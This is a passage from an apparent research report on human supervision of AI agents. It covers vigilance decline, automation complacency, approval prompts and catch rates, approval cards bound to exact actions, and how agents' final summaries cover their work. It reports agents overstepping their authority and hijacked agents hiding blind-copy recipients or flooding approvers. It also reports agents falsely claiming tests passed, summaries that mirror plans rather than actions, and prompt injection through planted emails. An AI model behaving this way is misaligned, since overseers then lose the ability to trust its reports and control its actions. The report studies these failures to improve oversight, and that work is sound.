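| Agent's error rate | Threshold ratio | Catch rate | Errors that get through | Correct actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 89% | 53 of 500 | 53 |
| 10% | 9 | 64% | 36 of 100 | 15 |
| 1% | 99 | 28% | 7 of 10 | 1 |

The catch rate falls from 89% to 28% even though the reviewer is ideal and never gets tired. Total harm still falls because there are fewer errors to miss. Even with nobody checking it, the agent with a 1% error rate would let only 10 errors through, compared with the 36 that get past a reviewer when the agent has a 10% error rate. A low catch rate alone is therefore poor evidence that a product has become more dangerous.

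The calculation assumes that false alarms and misses do equal harm, which is unrealistic for email. A needless interruption takes a few seconds of the user's time, while a forwarded bank statement may do a great deal of harm. To allow for this, the ideal reviewer multiplies the threshold ratio by the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the ratio for the most reliable agent returns to 1 and the catch rate to 89%. But the reviewer would then block about 105 correct actions for every 9 wrong ones, and few people would put up with that.

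Total harm can also rise again if people use an agent more because it is reliable. With equal costs, the person watching misses about as many errors in 7,300 actions by the agent that is wrong 1% of the time as in 1,000 actions by the agent that is wrong half the time. The error rate is also an average over ordinary use, but someone who sends a prompt injection chooses when the agent goes wrong.

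Real observers seem to adjust their thresholds in roughly this way. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity usually lowers both hits and false alarms, which suggests that people demand stronger evidence and stop searching sooner. The National Academies chapter suggests that people on a long watch may simply be learning how rare the signals are. It also reports that people who practised with frequent signals later did better than those who practised with rare ones, no matter how often signals appeared in the later test. A new user might therefore benefit from practising on a mailbox where the agent makes many mistakes.

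### Boredom, depletion or a stricter threshold

Psychologists have argued for six decades about whether observers' sensitivity to signals or their threshold for reporting them changes during a watch. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory reported that observers became more reluctant to report a signal but no worse at recognising one. In the same year Jane Mackworth and Taylor reported a loss of sensitivity. Their observers had to respond every five seconds, while Broadbent and Gregory's responded about once a minute or less. Some researchers concluded that a slow stream of events mainly shifts the threshold and a fast one reduces sensitivity.

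Klein and Feltmate give reasons to doubt that compromise. Observers in many vigilance studies raise hardly any false alarms, which makes d′ hard to estimate, and Teichner had refused to use the measure partly for that reason. Observers may also have stopped paying attention for a while because they looked away or were daydreaming. They would then miss real signals and raise no false alarms, and the statistics would look like a stricter threshold combined with lower sensitivity.

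Attention may fade because watching uses up specific mental resources faster than the observer can restore them, which is how Helton and Russell (2015) describe resource theory. The rival view is that the task demands too little, so people get bored and their thoughts drift. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* calls resource depletion the predominant account but says the debate is still open.

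A rest would help both an exhausted person and a bored one, so Mackworth's half-hour rest can't show which of the two makes attention fade. The effect of feedback is more informative. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* argues that resource theorists have trouble explaining why people who are told how they are doing should recover more during short pauses than people who aren't.

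The best design for a supervised mode depends on why attention fades. Exhausted users need shorter sessions, bored users need a bigger part in the work, such as choosing which senders to keep, and users whose threshold for flagging an error has become too strict need feedback that reminds them what the agent gets wrong. Only feedback has direct support in several of the experiments. Ordinary products rarely offer it because the software usually can't detect that the user has missed an error.

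### Trust that builds up

Unlike the radar observers, who searched for submarines without an automatic system, a user who supervises an agent has a system doing the work. If that system has usually been right, the user has a reason to check it less. Researchers call this reduced checking automation complacency.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that such complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The system's reliability was constantly high or constantly low for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

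After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. Constancy seems to have mattered as well as accuracy, since some of the less watchful participants had a consistently poor system. The same could happen with an email agent that behaves the same way every morning, and Summer Yue's overconfidence in OpenClaw may be an example.

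When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. This is the best experimental argument for watch mode, but it holds only if the user is really watching. A user who is also looking at a phone is more like the participants who had three tasks. Mackworth's observers had only one task and still got worse over time, so removing distractions may not be enough in a long session where little happens.

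An operator who doesn't follow the work may also lose track of what is going on. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task with an expert system and varied how much the system did. When the system failed, people with a poorer understanding of the situation took longer to decide what to do. The researchers thought this poorer understanding most likely came from passively receiving an answer instead of working through the problem. People who kept more control lost less of their understanding. Under full automation, people could still perceive the relevant facts but were worse at grasping what they meant. Similarly, someone supervising an email agent might know that it has answered their landlord, and even remember the sentence about March, without realising that the email gives notice on their flat.

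Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people with the tasks the designers could not automate. The operator must watch for faults, which nobody does well for long, and take over when something unusual happens, with skills that have faded from lack of practice. Bainbridge also doubted that people could check a computer that was used because it made decisions faster or better than they did. She concluded that the most successful systems, where operators rarely step in, may need the most spending on training.

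Part of this argument applies less well to email. A plant operator may be unable to tell whether the computer has chosen the right valve setting, but the tenant still knows best whether they are moving out. That advantage depends on keeping up with the correspondence. A tenant whose agent has dealt with the landlord for a year may have to ask the agent what they agreed to about the deposit.

Later experiments largely support Bainbridge. *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments. More automation improved performance in normal conditions and tended to reduce workload, but it made people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. However, these harms were most likely when the system selected actions rather than only helping people interpret information. An agent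 that proposes 300 messages to archive is selecting actions, so it is riskier in this respect than one that only summarises an inbox.

### Drivers who look at the road and still crash

Partly automated driving puts ordinary people in the same role, and investigators and researchers have studied it closely. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to supervise. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly predicted her path.

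The National Transportation Safety Board (2019) concluded that the probable cause of the collision was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It judged that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and also faulted Uber for doing too little to prevent it. Uber had recently gone from two people in each car to one, and managers rarely reviewed the recordings from the camera pointed at the operator.

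Carmakers use systems that respond to inattention during the drive, because a recording that nobody looks at can't bring a driver's attention back. A steering-wheel sensor detects whether the driver is holding or turning the wheel, and a camera can detect where the driver is looking. If either suggests inattention, the car gives a warning, and some cars slow down or turn off the assistance if the driver ignores it. Watch mode also responded to signs of inattention while the agent was working.

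*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested how well such reminders work. Drivers on a test track supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the obstacle. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes either.

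These drivers had seen the obstacle but had not understood that they needed to act. After the car had handled everything for half an hour, many apparently expected it to handle this too. The experiment was harsh because the conflict came suddenly, in a car that had shown no earlier weakness. A user reading an approval prompt is under no such time pressure. But the experiment distinguishes between looking and judging more clearly than any test of an agent has. Monitoring drivers is still worth doing, since an alarm might have made the operator in Tempe look up in time.

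### How much of this applies to an inbox

Researchers usually study the vigilance decrement in tasks that last from 40 minutes to several hours, according to *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, but an agent may sort an inbox in ten minutes. At least half of the final loss occurs within the first 15 minutes, according to the National Academies chapter, so a person watching a short run would still lose some attention. Even so, the decrement is probably a minor problem for someone who watches one errand and then does something else. It matters more for someone who supervises agents all afternoon.

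The simplicity of the laboratory signals is a bigger obstacle to applying the results. Mackworth's observers knew exactly what a skip looked like, while a user watching for overreach doesn't know what form it will take. Experiments with more complicated displays had mixed results. Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once and saw performance decline from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues used between 6 and 36 signal sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although people missed many signals throughout. The second result may be closer to supervising an agent, where the work is varied enough to hold some interest and hard enough that even a fresh observer misses things.

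The effect of rarity probably carries over better. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took under three seconds per picture, and the researchers doubted that radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, would make the same hasty errors. But the mammographers still missed more cancers in clinical practice. A user who approves three emails a day also works slowly, but after several months has seen hundreds of correct drafts and perhaps one or two wrong ones. People can also start to catch fewer errors within a single coding session.

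Complacency is the most likely problem, because agents closely reproduce the conditions that cause it. The user has other work, the agent is consistent, and checking feels more wasteful each time it turns up nothing. Nobody has repeated the flight-simulator experiment with people's own mailboxes, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Users would also have more reason to pay attention than the simulator participants did, because their own money and reputation would be at stake.

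### Whether agents weaken their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues go further than most of this research, arguing that using agents gradually erodes the abilities a person needs to supervise them, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate a task look for evidence and consider alternatives less often, so they get worse at both. They begin to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan. A novice who delegates from the start may never learn what a good reviewer needs to know.

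They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use approvals and complaints to evaluate or train their systems. If a tired user approves a fluent summary without reading the details, the developer counts the approval as a success. Training then favours confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next user less likely to look closely. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever a company treats a user's approval as evidence that the action was right.

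The evidence for the separate steps is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite, as initial evidence, a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. They also cite accounts by developers who found reviewing an agent's code stultifying. But writing an essay with a chatbot differs from checking an agent's actions in a mailbox, and boredom on the job doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a potential danger and don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent. Bainbridge's point that unused skills fade is better established, but it concerned operators who had spent years acquiring them.

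They reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a whole plan. This does make agents harder to use, but it doesn't show that people can't learn. They also expect agents to change faster than users can adapt.

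Another objection is that better-behaved agents will make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that perfect agents are unrealistic, partly because users want conflicting things. But the objection doesn't depend on agents being perfect. In the signal detection example, the agent with the lowest error rate did the least harm, although its reviewer caught the smallest share of its errors. Mitchell and colleagues have a stronger case when errors are rare and serious, such as a successful prompt injection, because a good average record gives the user little protection against them.

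Many of their proposed remedies follow from the older experiments. They suggest enforced breaks, regular practice doing the task without help, and asking users to record their own decision before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors to test whether the reviewer catches them, which resembles the bursts of frequent targets that helped people in visual search. They acknowledge that such tests amount to workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

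An employer could adopt most of this list, for example by rotating staff between tasks or having the agent's work approved by someone who gains nothing from approving it. The owner of a private mailbox has no colleague to take over, and benefits from approving the work because they want the inbox cleared. Planted errors are awkward there too, because the software must prevent a fake email to the landlord from being sent by accident. Practice without the agent's help is easier to arrange. The software could occasionally show the landlord's message and ask the user to choose yes or no before showing the agent's draft, so that they can compare their answer with the agent's.

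## Asking the user to approve each action

An approval prompt spares the user from watching hundreds of routine steps, but it fails if the agent doesn't ask or if the user approves a wrong action. OpenAI has measured how often its agents ask, and two studies from August 2026 measured how often people say no when they should.

### What makes a prompt appear

An approval prompt appears either because the model decides to ask or because the software around the model forces it to wait.

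Operator relied on the model to decide when to ask for approval. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, learns to follow a written policy that OpenAI supplies with the task, instead of learning one fixed policy in training as before, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Developers who build on the model can add their own policy. OpenAI can therefore correct its policy quickly, and a developer can make the rules stricter. But the model still has to recognise that the click it is about to make falls under the policy.

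An approval prompt enforced by code doesn't depend on the model to identify which actions need approval. If an agent can send email only by calling a tool such as send_message, a program between the agent and the mail server can hold every call until the user answers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites Summer Yue's case to show that an instruction in plain language is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

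The difference matters most when the model is mistaken about what the user wants. An agent that thinks "clear my inbox" covers the letter from the tax office has no reason to ask before deleting it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of this kind of misjudgement in dots. Each dot did a series of related tasks, and the limits of its authority often changed between tasks without the user saying so. Dots overstepped those limits moderately in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI found no severe breaches.

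A planted email could also persuade a model that the user has already agreed to something. Recent models resist such attacks well. Over 100 test runs, OpenAI delivered 50,000 simulated emails to dots, including 16,600 attacks, and recorded no successful attack. In the runs it inspected, the dots commonly held back the risky action and notified or asked the user. Enforced prompts are still useful because they would hold the call until the user approved it, even if a new kind of attack fooled the model.

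A weakness of enforcing approval in code is that the code must identify which actions need it. This is easy for a tool called send_message but harder for an agent that operates a screen, because a click on "Send" and a click on "Next page" are the same command with different coordinates.

Tool names and descriptions can mislead too. Yan built a program that used a language model to sort tools by their consequences, such as deleting or spending, and tested it on 100 tools it had not seen. Its main label matched the human label for 90% of them. In a simulation with rules that forbade one kind of action at a time, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools of the forbidden kind. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut that to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools it interfered with from 4% to 7%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so these are not error rates for a typical product.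 The program also judged each tool as a whole and ignored the details of individual calls, so it would have treated forwarding a message to the user's accountant the same as forwarding it to a stranger.

For email, it makes sense to require the user's approval for the few tools whose effects are obvious, such as sending, forwarding and permanent deletion, and to rely on the model's judgement for the rest.

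### How often agents ask when they should

Prompt recall is the share of actions that should trigger an approval prompt for which the agent actually asks. OpenAI has published it for several generations of models:

| Model | Figure published | Asked when it should | Asked in high-stakes cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Operator | January 2025 | 92% | – |
| Operator with o3 | May 2025 | 94% | 100% (payments) |
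| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91% | 99.9% to 100% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | March 2026 | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | March 2026 | 91% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 94% | 100% |

OpenAI changed the test twice, so the table can't be read as a trend. The first Operator scored 92% on 607 tasks, and the o3 version scored 94% on the same evaluation, a difference of about 12 tasks that could be chance. On the version used for ChatGPT agent, the two Operators scored 90.8% and 92.1%, so ChatGPT agent's 91.0% was not a drop from 94%. OpenAI also called the 91.0% an underestimate, because the test had marked many correct confirmations as failures. OpenAI tested the three models in the March 2026 rows on a third version.

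These models almost always ask before they complete a payment or send a message with serious consequences, but they miss more of the ordinary cases. If an agent asks before 94% of the actions that need approval, and an inbox job includes ten such actions, it has only a 54% chance of asking before all ten, assuming the misses are independent.

Recall also says nothing about needless prompts. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, and its user would soon stop reading.

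OpenAI reported how often GPT-6 Astra caused harm with and without a confirmation policy. The test used adversarial tasks in realistic workplace software, including email, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused files. The policy reduced the rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, because it rarely caused harm even without the policy.

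The policy worked best against unauthorised payments, cutting Sol's rate from 38.0% to 7.4%. It reduced Sol's rate of unauthorised messages from 12.9% to 8.4%, but Astra's rate of data leaks barely changed, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These figures measure how the policy changes the agent's behaviour, not whether a person who sees the resulting prompt would answer it correctly.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

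Anthropic tested how people respond to permission prompts in a study it published when it made auto mode the default for its coding agent, Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment where the agent regularly asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

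The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The human rate has a margin of error of about two percentage points for people in these conditions.

The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the reviewer had allowed, so both missed 110. Combining their decisions would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. People caught about 5% of the commands that got past the reviewer, a smaller share than they caught overall, so they did not compensate for what it missed.

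Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without reading them after many routine ones. Part of the decline may instead reflect who reached the later prompts, since people who click through quickly get to their fiftieth prompt sooner.

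But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because on these figures a product that showed each user only a handful of prompts would still let through more than four in five dangerous commands.

Anthropic also reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were fine. It becomes worrying when combined with the experiment, which shows what can happen to the rare command that isn't fine.

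Many users have turned off some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 62% had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

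The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they are evidently willing to say no when asked about what they want done. This figure doesn't measure how often users catch errors, because they may reject an error-free plan when they prefer a different approach or have just thought of something to add. Plans are also rarer than command prompts, and they arrive before the user has waited for any work. For email, the comparison suggests putting the important questions into the plan, such as which senders the agent may archive and what it should tell the landlord. It doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous step buried in a plan.

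The experiment has several limitations. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to justify a product change that lets its agent work longer without interruption. It also chose the comparison and reported the results itself. It did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer blocked in the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

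The testers had no files of their own to lose. Some may have noticed a destructive command and approved it because they assumed, correctly, that it would do no real harm in a test environment. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than they would be at home.

Willison, who doubts many claims about agent security, accepted that constant confirmation requests don't produce safe behaviour. He also pointed to the 11% of commands that the automated reviewer missed.

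### A simulated day with seven unrequested actions

Yan studied a setting closer to email than command prompts in a coding tool. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. It worked on their inbox and calendar in the morning, got them to the airport in the afternoon, and wrapped up their travel plans in the evening. Of the day's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the stated tasks, such as sending an RSVP to a dinner host. The other 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

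Each participant used one of three arrangements. Some approved or denied every action. Others had a model that let 8 harmless actions through and sent them the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach. The rest began by choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Actions outside those categories ran without a prompt.

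| | Approve every action | Model sorts, person decides the rest | Self-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent deciding | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who approved every action blocked the most overreach, and people who wrote their own rules blocked the least, with an adjusted gap of 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between self-written rules and the model's sorting was about 15 points, but it was not statistically significant under Yan's stricter correction for multiple comparisons.

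The rules failed mostly because they postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), and they usually agreed when the agent asked. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 in a prompt, and 15 ran under a rule that allowed them automatically.

The private information category is the clearest example. Both actions in it were overreach, so choosing "never" would have had no downside for participants. Ten of the 35 chose it, and 23 chose "ask me first". Participants couldn't know what would happen that day, so keeping the decision open must have seemed prudent. But many did not stick to their earlier views. They approved 24 of the 56 prompted actions for which they had answered "never" to a matching question before the day began.

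It is unclear why people who had written rules said yes more often. Wary participants' "never" rules had already blocked some actions, so the prompts they saw were not a random selection. That can't be the whole reason, since the group did worse even when the automatic blocks are counted in its favour. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan didn't test this, though participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, including those who blocked the least.

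The study has weaknesses that could affect these numbers. It has a single author and used one scripted day with no real money or messages. After the initial random assignment, Yan recruited extra people only for the group that wrote rules. Without them, that group had 16 people and the gap was similar, at 25 points, so the extra recruitment probably didn't create the result. Yan also registered the analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering one afterwards.

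The definition of overreach matters more. Yan counted a call to the airport to confirm the flight as overreach because the task hadn't mentioned it. In the group asked to approve each action, 30 of 34 people allowed the call, and many would presumably welcome it in real life. Excluding the call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach instead of 60%.

### Why the two human rates differ so much

People caught 13.6% of the bad actions in one study and 59.6% in the other. The studies differ in almost every respect, and neither varied one condition at a time, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the gap. Several of the differences, though, would be expected to shift the catch rate in the same direction.

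In Yan's study, seven of 18 approval prompts were for bad actions, compared with one in a whole session of Anthropic's study. People who see a bad action every few prompts keep looking for the next one, as the research on rare targets would predict.

Yan also described each action in plain words, such as "Read your private messages", and participants could open another panel to see the tool's name. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had to work out what a shell command would do. These commands can be long, and a destructive one can differ from a routine one by a few characters.

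Yan's sessions were also shorter. Participants finished in about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires, while some of Anthropic's testers had answered more than 50 prompts before the dangerous one appeared. Session length explains only part of the difference, because Anthropic's testers caught just 17% of dangerous prompts even when they appeared early.

Yan's participants had an advantage over Anthropic's testers because they were asked about things everyone understands, such as whether they wanted an assistant to read their private messages. Expertise should have favoured the testers, who were professionals facing a clearly dangerous command, while Yan's participants had no software background and were judging matters as minor as $12 of travel insurance.

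The two groups also had different reasons to pay attention. Anthropic hired people for a coding study and didn't tell them it was about permission prompts, so they probably treated approving a prompt as a step toward finishing the job. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant". Before the day began, they also answered eight questions, several of which described an assistant doing something nobody had asked for, such as looking through their financial accounts. Those questions amounted to a briefing on what to watch for, so the 59.6% may be higher than the same people would have managed without them.

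Signal detection theory offers a rough check on these explanations. People in Yan's study who approved every action refused about 6% of the necessary ones. Together with their catch rate, that gives a d′, a measure of how well they told bad actions from good ones, of about 1.8. Suppose that Anthropic's testers refused harmless prompts as often as Claude Code users refuse prompts in general, which is 3% of the time. If the testers had been as good at telling bad actions from good ones as the people in Yan's study, and only more reluctant to object, they would have caught about 47% of the dangerous commands, but they caught 13.6%. On that assumption, they must also have been worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, either because the commands were hard to understand or because the testers weren't reading them.

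Real email users resemble the participants in each study in some ways. Like Yan's participants, they understand the subject and may see plain language. But as in Anthropic's experiment, bad actions are rare, nobody has briefed the users, and the prompts interrupt something else they are doing. Unlike the participants in either study, they have their own reputation at stake. A new user with a well-worded prompt might start near Yan's figure and move towards Anthropic's over months of correct drafts, but no one has followed real email users for long enough to check.

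Neither result comes close to the nearly 98% catch rate that OpenAI's risk estimate for Operator would require. Users may catch an email to the wrong Maria more easily than overreach or a disguised command, but no experiment so far supports designing on the assumption that they will stop nearly everything.

### From security warnings to agent prompts

Computer users had learned to ignore warnings and permission requests long before AI agents existed. *Let the Agent Do It?*, by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), summarises the research on browser warnings and security dialogues. People can pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly, an effect called habituation, and its appearance also affects how they respond. Studies of Android permissions found that people paid limited attention to the requests and often didn't understand them.

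Habituation differs from the vigilance decrement because a habituated user still sees the prompt but no longer treats it as new information. Approval prompts for agents are especially likely to cause habituation. A browser warning signals a possible problem, whereas a prompt that appears before every sent email gives no indication of whether that email is a mistake.

Salerno and colleagues also asked software practitioners how they decide whether to approve requests. They interviewed 18 coding-agent users between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and about a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and the researchers suspect the last one is too low.

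Few practitioners assess a request in full. They use shortcuts instead, with 31.8% checking which file the request names and 25.2% looking at the command or the title. About three quarters look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so for requests they didn't expect. Two thirds are less likely to approve a request that doesn't fit the task.

Such shortcuts could work reasonably well against a crude attack on an inbox. If the user asked the agent to archive newsletters and it requests approval to forward a bank statement, the request is unexpected and unrelated to the task. Overreach is harder to catch this way because it usually seems to fit the task. A wrong sentence in an otherwise appropriate reply would also pass, since the type of action and the recipient would look normal.

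Another common shortcut is to trust any action that only reads. In the survey, 98.1% of practitioners were more willing to grant read-only access. That is sensible in a code folder but less so in a mailbox, where reading alone carries risks. The practitioners seem to recognise this, as 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to their email or other personal information.

One interviewee said of this burden, "every 10 seconds I have to click something." Yan's participants decided at about that pace, spending 142 seconds on 18 prompts. A person can keep up that pace for one simulated day, but an agent that asks this often throughout a working day leaves its user little time for anything else.

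### Fewer prompts

The obvious remedy is to ask less often, so that people pay attention to each prompt. Anthropic's figures support this, since people caught about three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as after 50 prompts. Yan's results are less encouraging. In one condition, a model removed eight harmless actions and left ten prompts, seven of them for overreach. Participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no more than those who saw all 18 prompts. Perhaps 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. Cutting prompts probably helps most in products that now show dozens in a sitting.

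It also matters who chooses which prompts to drop. Users who are tired of prompts tend to make drastic cuts, as the broad rules in Claude Code suggest. Yan proposes that the software look for a pattern in the user's answers and suggest a narrow rule for them to confirm. For instance, after the user approves several messages to the same colleague, the agent could offer to stop asking about that colleague but still ask about new recipients.

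Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. Under Yan's proposal, the user would at least see the rule and have to approve it. But a user who has clicked "Allow" forty times without reading may approve the rule without reading it too. A safer version would exclude actions the user could not undo and show a few past messages the rule would have let through.

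Users also need an explanation of "ask me first", because in Yan's study it led mostly to approvals, even though it looks like the cautious middle option. Yan suggests that a settings page should show examples of what will trigger a prompt and estimate how often prompts will appear. A user who learns that "ask me first" means 15 questions a day might decide some of them in advance.

### Prompts that state the effect

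Users can judge an approval prompt more easily when it states what the action will do. Suppose an agent tries to create a mail filter. The software could display the tool's name, create_filter, with a string of settings, or it could display "Forward all future email from your bank to an address you have never written to". Many people would not understand the tool name and settings, but most would refuse the action if they read the plain description.

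A prompt's wording can also persuade people to approve an action. In Yan's study, the prompt for the airport call stated a helpful purpose, "to confirm your flight", and people approved it far more often than any other overreach. The call was also cheap and harmless, so the wording may not have been decisive. Still, giving the agent's reason in the same sentence as the action makes the action sound already decided. It would be safer for the prompt to state the effect first and label the reason as the agent's own.

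The answers an approval prompt offers matter as much as its question. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. A tenant who rejects the draft to the landlord may object to one sentence, or may not want the agent to write to the landlord at all. If the only way to refuse is a "Deny" button, the agent has to guess which the tenant meant, and a wrong guess leads to another prompt. They also recommend showing whether the user can reverse the action, which would help people save their effort for the messages they can't take back.

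### Approving exactly what will happen

Even a clear approval prompt doesn't protect the user if the agent then does something other than what the prompt describes. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had approved an action expecting the agent to do one thing, but it did another.

European payment rules require the code that approves a remote payment to be tied to the amount and the payee, and the payer must see both. If either changes, the code stops working. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. In its design, a separate program that the agent can't reach receives the proposed action, writes the approval card from the action itself, and stores the action. Once the user approves, the program carries out only the stored version. For an email, the approval would cover every recipient, the text and the attachments,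 and a change to any of them would require a new approval.

What the approval card shows the user matters as much as binding the approval to a specific action. In one example, a hijacked agent sends a report to the user's boss, as requested, but adds a blind copy to an attacker's address. If the agent writes the card's description, it can leave out the blind copy, and the user sees nothing wrong. A card generated from the actual message lists both the boss and the attacker's address.

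Kodathala and colleagues tried both versions of this example on 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the request when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the accurate card. This shows that the accurate card contains the necessary information, but none of their tests involved people, so they don't show whether a busy user would read it. The design also doesn't prevent an agent from overwhelming the approver with requests. When a hijacked agent flooded a simulated human approver, it still succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time.

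## Showing the agent's work so that errors can be seen

An accurate approval card lets a user judge one action, but it doesn't reveal whether the agent missed a later email from the landlord or archived the wrong 40 messages before starting the reply. To find that out, the user needs a trace, the record of plans, actions, screenshots and summaries that the agent shows.

### What the supervisor sees

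Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser, displays most of the usual kinds of trace:

- The plan lists the steps the agent intends to take, and the user can edit it before work starts.
- The action list describes each click or search in words.
- A live view shows the browser while the agent is using it.
- Screenshots taken at regular intervals preserve what the live view showed, and an icon beside an action opens the matching one.
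- Short summaries cover each group of actions, and a final one reports the result.

The plan, live view, action list and final summary can each hide a mistake. The agent writes its plan before opening any messages, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of an action. For example, "Reply to Maria" is a sound step even if the agent later picks the wrong Maria. The live view shows the wrong address, but perhaps only for a second. The action list records it permanently, but among several hundred other lines if the agent has also sorted the newsletters. The final summary is short enough to read, but the agent decides what goes into it.

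### What the final summary leaves out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much of an agent's work its closing message covers. The study compared the closing message with the automatically recorded log in 5,851 sessions in which developers had used coding agents. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the actions.

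A summary has to leave some things out, because one that mentioned everything would be as long as the log. False claims are a worse problem. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no upload. An email agent could similarly report that it had replied to the landlord when the reply was still in the drafts folder. The two real cases don't show how often agents make false claims. The researchers used a language model to judge whether claims were true, but it disagreed with human labels so often that they drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

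They also found that agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. When an agent followed its plan, its closing message tended to match what it had done. The further it strayed from the plan, the more the message resembled the plan instead of the agent's actions.

That finding is a reason not to treat a good plan as evidence of good work, as the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often did. One said he looked at the plan and didn't care what happened in between. A user who reads only the plan and the summary may be reassured because the two agree, even if the agent did something else.

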